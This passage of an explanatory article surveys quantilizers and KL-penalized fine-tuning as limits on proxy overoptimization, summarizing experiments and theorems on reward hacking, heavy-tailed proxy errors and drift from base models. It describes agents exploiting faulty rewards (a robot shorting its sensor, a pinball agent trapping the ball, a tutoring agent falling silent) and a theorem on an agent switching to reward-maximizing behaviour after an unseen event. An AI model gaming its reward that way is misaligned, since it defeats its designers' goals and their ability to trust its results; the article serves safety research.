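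The base distribution also matters for an objection that would otherwise make quantilizers look pointless. According to this objection, a q-quantilizer is practically the same as a maximizer that may use only log2(1/q) bits to specify its strategy, which is ten bits at q = 1/1,024. There are only about a thousand ten-bit strategies, so if the base distribution favours short descriptions, the best of them has roughly a thousandth of the total probability, and a quantilizer with a slightly smaller q does at least as well as the ten-bit maximizer. Conversely, a maximizer can use a fixed random-number generator to list strategies. One from the top thousandth will probably appear within the first few thousand, and the maximizer needs little more than ten bits to give its position. MIRI researchers had already considered restricting an AI's output to make it safe and were not satisfied with that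 approach, so by this argument they should not be satisfied with quantilizers either.

The equivalence seems right for scores, but safety depends on what the bits select from. If the strategies are arbitrary computer programs, a few more bits may be enough to specify a short, dangerous one. But ten bits of selection among samples of ordinary human behaviour can only pick out one of about a thousand things a person might well have done.

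### Early tests

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that sometimes observe the wrong reward. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the highest possible reading. A maximizer would stay in the shower. The paper's quantilizing agent instead explores until it has visited every state, then picks a random state from those whose observed reward is at least δ and stays there. Strictly speaking, this agent is a satisficer that chooses randomly among acceptable states, since δ is a threshold and not a fraction.

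Everitt and colleagues proved a bound on how much reward this agent loses, with rewards running from 0 to 1. They assume that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that a fraction f of the states are corrupt. They also assume that at least a fraction 1 − δ of all states give a reward of δ or more. In the worst case, every corrupt state is on the list and has a true reward of 0. The agent then picks a corrupt state with probability at most f/(1 − δ), and otherwise gets at least δ. The best threshold is δ = 1 − √f, which guarantees an average true reward of at least (1 − √f)². If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the agent loses at most about 0.06 compared with the best possible agent.

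They also ran a small experiment on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0. There were one, two or four good tiles worth 0.9, and the empty tiles were worth 0.1. They compared Q-learning, a standard method that learns to maximize observed reward, with three quantilizing agents and a softmax version of Q-learning, which chooses better-looking actions more often but not always. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each.

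| Good tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

The quantilizing agents usually did far better, but their results varied a lot between runs because an agent that picked the corrupt tile stayed on it. With only one good tile, agents using the theorem's recommended threshold of 0.8 did hardly better than Q-learning. The grid doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions, since most of its tiles give a reward of only 0.1.

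Whether random choice helps depends on what the agent samples. Everitt and colleagues describe a case in which one action leads to a good state and all the others lead to a corrupt one. A softmax agent nearly always ends up in the corrupt state because so many actions lead there, and a quantilizer with a uniform base distribution over actions would do as badly. Their own agent chooses evenly between the two states, but only because it samples states rather than actions. For tasks in which an agent can't stay in one good state, they define a more general version that samples among policies earning their rewards in different places, but they describe it as unsuitable for practical use.

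Carey tested quantilizers on harder tasks with human demonstrations. He gave each of three simulated environments a proxy that differs from the real goal:

| Environment | Demonstrations | Proxy | How the maximizer exploited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | how far right the car is | stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 3,835 | how far it leans forward | leaned forward and fell over |
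| Video Pinball | 380 | the game's own score | trapped the ball between two bumpers |

Video Pinball closely resembles the test bed that the 2016 agenda proposed. In Carey's version, the designer wants a high score without the bumper trick, so the true objective subtracts points for the time the ball spends trapped. To build a quantilizer, he ranked the demonstrations by proxy score and trained a neural network to imitate only the top fraction q, using values of q down to 0.01.

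In all three environments the reward maximizer got a high proxy score but did badly on the true objective, and the quantilizers beat it. The quantilizer clearly beat a network that imitated all the demonstrations only in Hopper, and only at q = 0.01. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball the quantilizers did somewhat worse than that network. According to the paper's abstract, quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but the maximizer is the only one of the two that it beat in all three.

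The pattern is also the reverse of what the theory would suggest. Video Pinball is the only one of the three where the unstated reward has an upper limit, so the guarantee applies only there. But the guarantee is for an exact quantilizer, and a network trained on limited examples only approximates one. In Video Pinball a smaller q didn't even reliably raise the proxy score. A shortage of data may be part of the reason, since the top 1% of the demonstrations is about 38 examples in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball.

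These experiments are small and early, and there seems to have been no large-scale test of quantilizers themselves since. Later researchers have mostly tested related methods that draw several outputs from a trained model and use a proxy to choose among them. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) develops ways to balance a high proxy score against staying close to the original model. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that control robots. As the number of candidate actions grew, picking the top scorer increasingly favoured actions whose scores were too high, so the researchers also tried spreading the choice over several high-scoring candidates.

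## Limiting drift from a base model in language-model training

Developers of language models have used something close to a quantilizer on a large scale, mostly without meaning to. They start with a base model that already writes plausible text, then use reinforcement learning to make it score well on a proxy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the proxy is a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Training against the reward model alone can produce nonsense that scores well, so developers also penalize the model for moving away from the base model, a method called KL-regularized fine-tuning.

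The charge uses KL divergence. If π is a policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability, then:

KL(π‖base) = sum over all outputs of π(output) × ln(π(output) / base(output))

The KL divergence, measured in nats, is the natural logarithm of the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one, averaged over the outputs the new policy produces. If the new policy makes everything it produces ten times as likely as before, the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.30 nats.

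Training looks for the policy that maximizes E[r] − β × KL(π‖base), where r is the proxy reward and β is the price of each nat. The exact solution, from which Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive their results, is:

π(output) = base(output) × exp(r(output)/β) / Z

Z rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. For any policy, the objective equals β ln Z minus β times the policy's KL divergence from this solution. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so no other policy achieves as high an objective.

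The solution is the Boltzmann optimizer of Cross and colleagues with k = 1/β. Korbak, Perez and Buckley pointed out in 2022 that it also has the form of Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, and exp(r/β) serves as the evidence that an output is good. With a low β, the proxy counts as strong evidence.

### How far the comparison with quantilizers holds

Like RLHF with a KL budget, a quantilizer shifts a trusted distribution toward high scores, and neither method can produce an output to which the base distribution gives zero probability, so people sometimes describe RLHF as quantilizing by accident. But a quantilizer limits how much more likely each action can become, while a KL budget limits only the average increase in log probability over the new policy's outputs.

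Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from the base model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. An output can be kept only if it appears among the n draws, so its probability of being kept is at most n times its probability under the base model. The KL divergence of the resulting distribution from the base model is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The earlier example shows the difference. It has 100 equally likely actions with scores from 1 to 100, and the highest-scoring action is the harmful one.

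| Rule | KL (nats) | Average proxy score | Chance of the harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1-quantilizer | 2.30 | 95.5 | 10% |
| Best of 10 | 1.40 | 91.4 | 9.6% |
| Best of 26 | 2.29 | 96.8 | 23% |
| Best-scoring policy for the KL budget | 2.30 | 96.8 | 24% |
| Most harmful policy for the KL budget | 2.30 | 82.0 | 64% |

With evenly spaced scores, the training target would be the fourth row. The target would move toward the last row if the proxy rated the harmful action far above everything else, which is the kind of error a designer most needs protection from.

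The gap is much wider for rare disasters. If the base model takes a disastrous action one time in a billion, a 0.1-quantilizer takes it at most one time in 100 million, but a policy with a KL budget of 2.30 nats can take it up to about 13% of the time.

### What happens as a model drifts

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurement of this drift. Human judgments are expensive, so they had a large reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. Its verdicts on pairs of answers served as training data for smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized language models against the proxies and tracked the large model's score, which counted as the true reward. It rose at first and later fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for constants that depend on the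 proxy, these formulas fit the gain in true reward:

- best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × ln d)

They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it also predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the damage. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that learn from human preferences without training a separate reward model.

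Gao and colleagues found in 2022 that reinforcement learning required far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL limit on optimization that is safe for one method may be too loose or too tight for another. They also found that a KL penalty didn't raise the true reward at a given KL distance from the base model. The penalty had the same effect as stopping early, although they warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

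Stopping early helps only if the true reward rises at first. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example with five possible outputs and two faulty proxies.

| Output | Base probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
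| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The base model's average true reward is 0.31. Under proxy A, the KL-regularized solution's true reward rises to 0.67 and then drops to 0.40 as the penalty shrinks. With best-of-n sampling, it peaks at 0.68 and then falls toward 0.10 as n grows. Proxy B's large error is on output a, which the base model already produces half the time, so the true reward falls from the start.

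The two cases differ in the correlation between proxy and true reward across the base model's outputs, which is 0.93 for A and −0.43 for B. The first small step away from the base model raises the true reward exactly when this correlation is positive. Developers can check whether it is positive by having people judge a sample of base-model outputs, but they can't learn from the sample where the true reward peaks, because output e, which ruins proxy A, turns up only once in 200 draws.

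### Heavy-tailed errors

Some proxy errors make a KL penalty ineffective, however strict it is. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, some policies have an enormous average proxy reward and almost no KL divergence from it. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve.

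Suppose a base model's output has a 1/t³ chance of getting a proxy reward above t. A new policy behaves like the base model, except that one time in 10,000 it produces an output with a reward above a million. This raises the average proxy reward by at least 100, but the new policy's KL divergence from the base model is only about 0.003 nats. If the huge rewards are errors, people get no benefit from those outputs, and the other 9,999 in every 10,000 are no better than before.

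If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, loosening the penalty makes the expected true reward grow without bound.

The problem extends beyond KL. Kwa and colleagues also studied an agent that picks at random among outputs whose proxy reward passes a threshold, which is what a quantilizer does as q shrinks. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, including errors that are independent of true quality, heavy tails return this agent's expected true reward to the base model's level.

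To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models. On 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat, rewards from one, Starling 7B-alpha, roughly followed a bell curve, which is light-tailed. A search for inputs with extreme rewards found none worth exploiting. Using the best one 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of divergence from the base model and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. These results are mildly reassuring, but light-tailed rewards only suggest light-tailed errors, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. Light tails also make the decline that Gao and colleagues measured harder to explain. The decline probably occurred because real errors are not independent of quality, since features that earn undeserved reward often make an answer worse.

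Maier and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that nobody can measure the tail of the error, because that would require a mathematical description of what people want, and they consider the harmful case a plausible default. They suggest stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or limiting the model's capacity. They don't support their argument with experiments.

Capping the reward removes heavy tails, but it can create a new error where extremes matter, as with a trading agent's profits and losses. A cap also doesn't make ordinary KL budgets safe. Wahi shows that if proxy errors always lie within a range of width M, the average error can grow by at most M × √(KL/2). At 2 nats this limit equals M, which the growth could never exceed anyway, and fine-tuned models often diverge from the base model by much more than 2 nats.

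### A base model is only an imitation

Like a quantilizer's learned base distribution, a base model only imitates people, and Cohen and colleagues show that a KL penalty toward an imitator does not ensure that the new policy is close to the people it imitates. Training the imitator keeps the divergence of the people from the imitator small, and the penalty keeps the divergence of the new policy from the imitator small, but the new policy can still diverge widely from the people. If the people never do something and the imitator gives it a tiny probability, a policy identical to the imitator has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator and an infinite one from the people.

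Their main theorem shows how a capable agent could use this. An ideal Bayesian imitator that has observed trusted people for years weighs different hypotheses about what they will do next. One is that they will go on as before. Another is that they will go on as before until some simple event that has never happened, and from then on do whatever maximizes the agent's reward. Both fit the data equally well, so the imitator can give more weight to the first only because it is simpler. Each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's weight. If the second needs 20 more bits, an agent can switch to it after the event with a one-time divergence from the imitator of roughly 14 nats, and then follow it indefinitely with almost no further divergence.

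More data hardly helps, because it doesn't refute the second hypothesis and only makes events that have never happened a little harder to describe. In the theory, the safe budget grows with the data more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity.

No real model is an ideal Bayesian imitator, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. Mixtral wrote a student's lines in a conversation, while an agent trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's. The agent was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies, as scored by another model. Mixtral was also the base model, and the agent's design guaranteed that its total KL divergence from Mixtral over a 256-token conversation stayed within 10 or 20 nats. An ordinary per-token penalty had not worked because either the agent found a high-scoring strategy and the penalty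 became negligible, or the penalty stopped it from learning at all.

The agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward, and once the two had fallen silent, Mixtral predicted more silence. Nearly all the KL cost came in the first few turns. GPT-3.5 then compared pairs of conversations and chose the better teacher:

| Comparison | Share of wins |
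|---|---|
| Base model against the 10-nat agent | 84.7% to 15.3% |
| Base model against the 20-nat agent | 88.7% to 11.3% |
| 10-nat agent against the 20-nat agent | 82.3% to 17.7% |

A budget of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour that occurs about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly ignore a student who says "I didn't want to bother you", so the agent had probably moved further from real people than from Mixtral. Longer conversations with the same total budget had at least as large a share of empty replies, even though the budget per token was smaller. A low divergence per token is therefore not very reassuring when an agent works for a long time.

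The experiment supports the claim that agents can amplify simple behaviour that an imitator fails to rule out. It doesn't test the more alarming claim that this behaviour will be a plan for seizing control of the reward.

The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps every hypothesis about the trusted people that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns to it. If three hypotheses put an action at 50%, 30% and zero, it gets zero. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a human for help. These requests become rarer over time. As long as the true hypothesis is among those kept, an agent that stays within a KL budget of the imitator also stays within that budget of the trusted people. But nobody knows how to compute such an imitator, even approximately, at the scale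 of a language model, and the remedy would also rule out good strategies that no human would think of.

### Penalizing something else

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes penalizing differences in how often the trained policy and the base policy reach each state, which is also the idea behind quantilal control. The usual penalty compares the actions that the two policies take in the same situation. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, an agent that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy by that measure, while the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. The same problem arises when a quantilizer makes many decisions in a row.

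They also replace KL with χ² divergence, which averages the probability ratio instead of its logarithm and so penalizes making rare actions common much more heavily. In the 100-action example, limiting χ² divergence to that of the 0.1-quantilizer allows a probability of at most 31% on the harmful action, compared with 64% under the equivalent KL limit. For the one-in-a-billion action, the maximum is about 1 in 10,500, compared with 13% under KL.

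They proved a lower bound on the true reward that holds whenever the proxy correlates with the true reward under the base policy. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, and higher is better. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
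| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse, but only the penalty on states clearly beat the base policy in all four cases. Each figure uses the penalty strength that performed best. A designer who can't measure the true reward would have to guess that strength, though the penalty on states also worked over a wider range of strengths. Penalties on states and on actions are the same for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but they differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

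Another approach is to repair the proxy and drop the limit on drift. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, repeatedly picked the outputs that a reward model scored highest and trained it to score them lower, while requiring it to keep predicting the human preferences in its data. They then trained a small model to summarize Reddit posts and had a larger model compare its summaries with human-written ones.

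| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate against humans | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | no | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | no | 40.8% | 114.0 |

With the ordinary reward model, training produced a useful model only when the penalty was included. The model in the last row moved very far from its base and still did well, so distance is not harmful in itself. Pessimism worked in place of the penalty here but did not clearly improve on it. The comparison covers one task and one small model.

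Theoretical work by Monteiro Paes and colleagues (2026) quantifies how loosening a KL penalty, by lowering its coefficient β, amplifies errors in the proxy reward. An error multiplies an output's weight in the optimal policy by exp(error/β), so overrating an output by one point multiplies its weight by 2.7 when β is 1 and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Averaging several reward models reduces this effect if they don't share the same mistakes. They also calculated the highest reward that any policy can reach for a given KL divergence from the base model. In tests on summarization and safety, best-of-n came close to this limit, while two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, stayed well below it. A method closer to the limit gains more proxy reward for the same divergence, which is an advantage only as long as the proxy is accurate.

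When the proxy is poor, *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) recommends drawing n outputs and choosing among them at random, with higher-scoring outputs more likely to be chosen. This softer rule reduced overoptimization in the paper's experiments. It also still limits each output's probability to n times its probability under the base model, because an output must be among the n draws to be chosen.

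### Current practice

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all leading language models were trained with a KL penalty toward a base model. In May 2026, Monteiro Paes and colleagues still listed KL-constrained reinforcement learning and best-of-n as the most common ways to align a model with human preferences.

Some developers have dropped the penalty for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programs with tests. ByteDance's DAPO, an openly published training method from 2025, omits it because a model that learns long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. Mistral dropped it for its Magistral models the same year because the models drifted a long way even with the penalty, and keeping a copy of the base model used computing power. DeepSeek kept a penalty for V3.2 but reported that a weak one, or none, could work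 better in mathematics.

These training methods still limit how far each update moves the model from its own recent version, but many updates together can move it any distance from the base model. The argument for dropping the penalty is that a checker is much harder to exploit than a reward model. This is most convincing for mathematical answers that are simply right or wrong, and less so for software, where tests cover only part of what a program should do.
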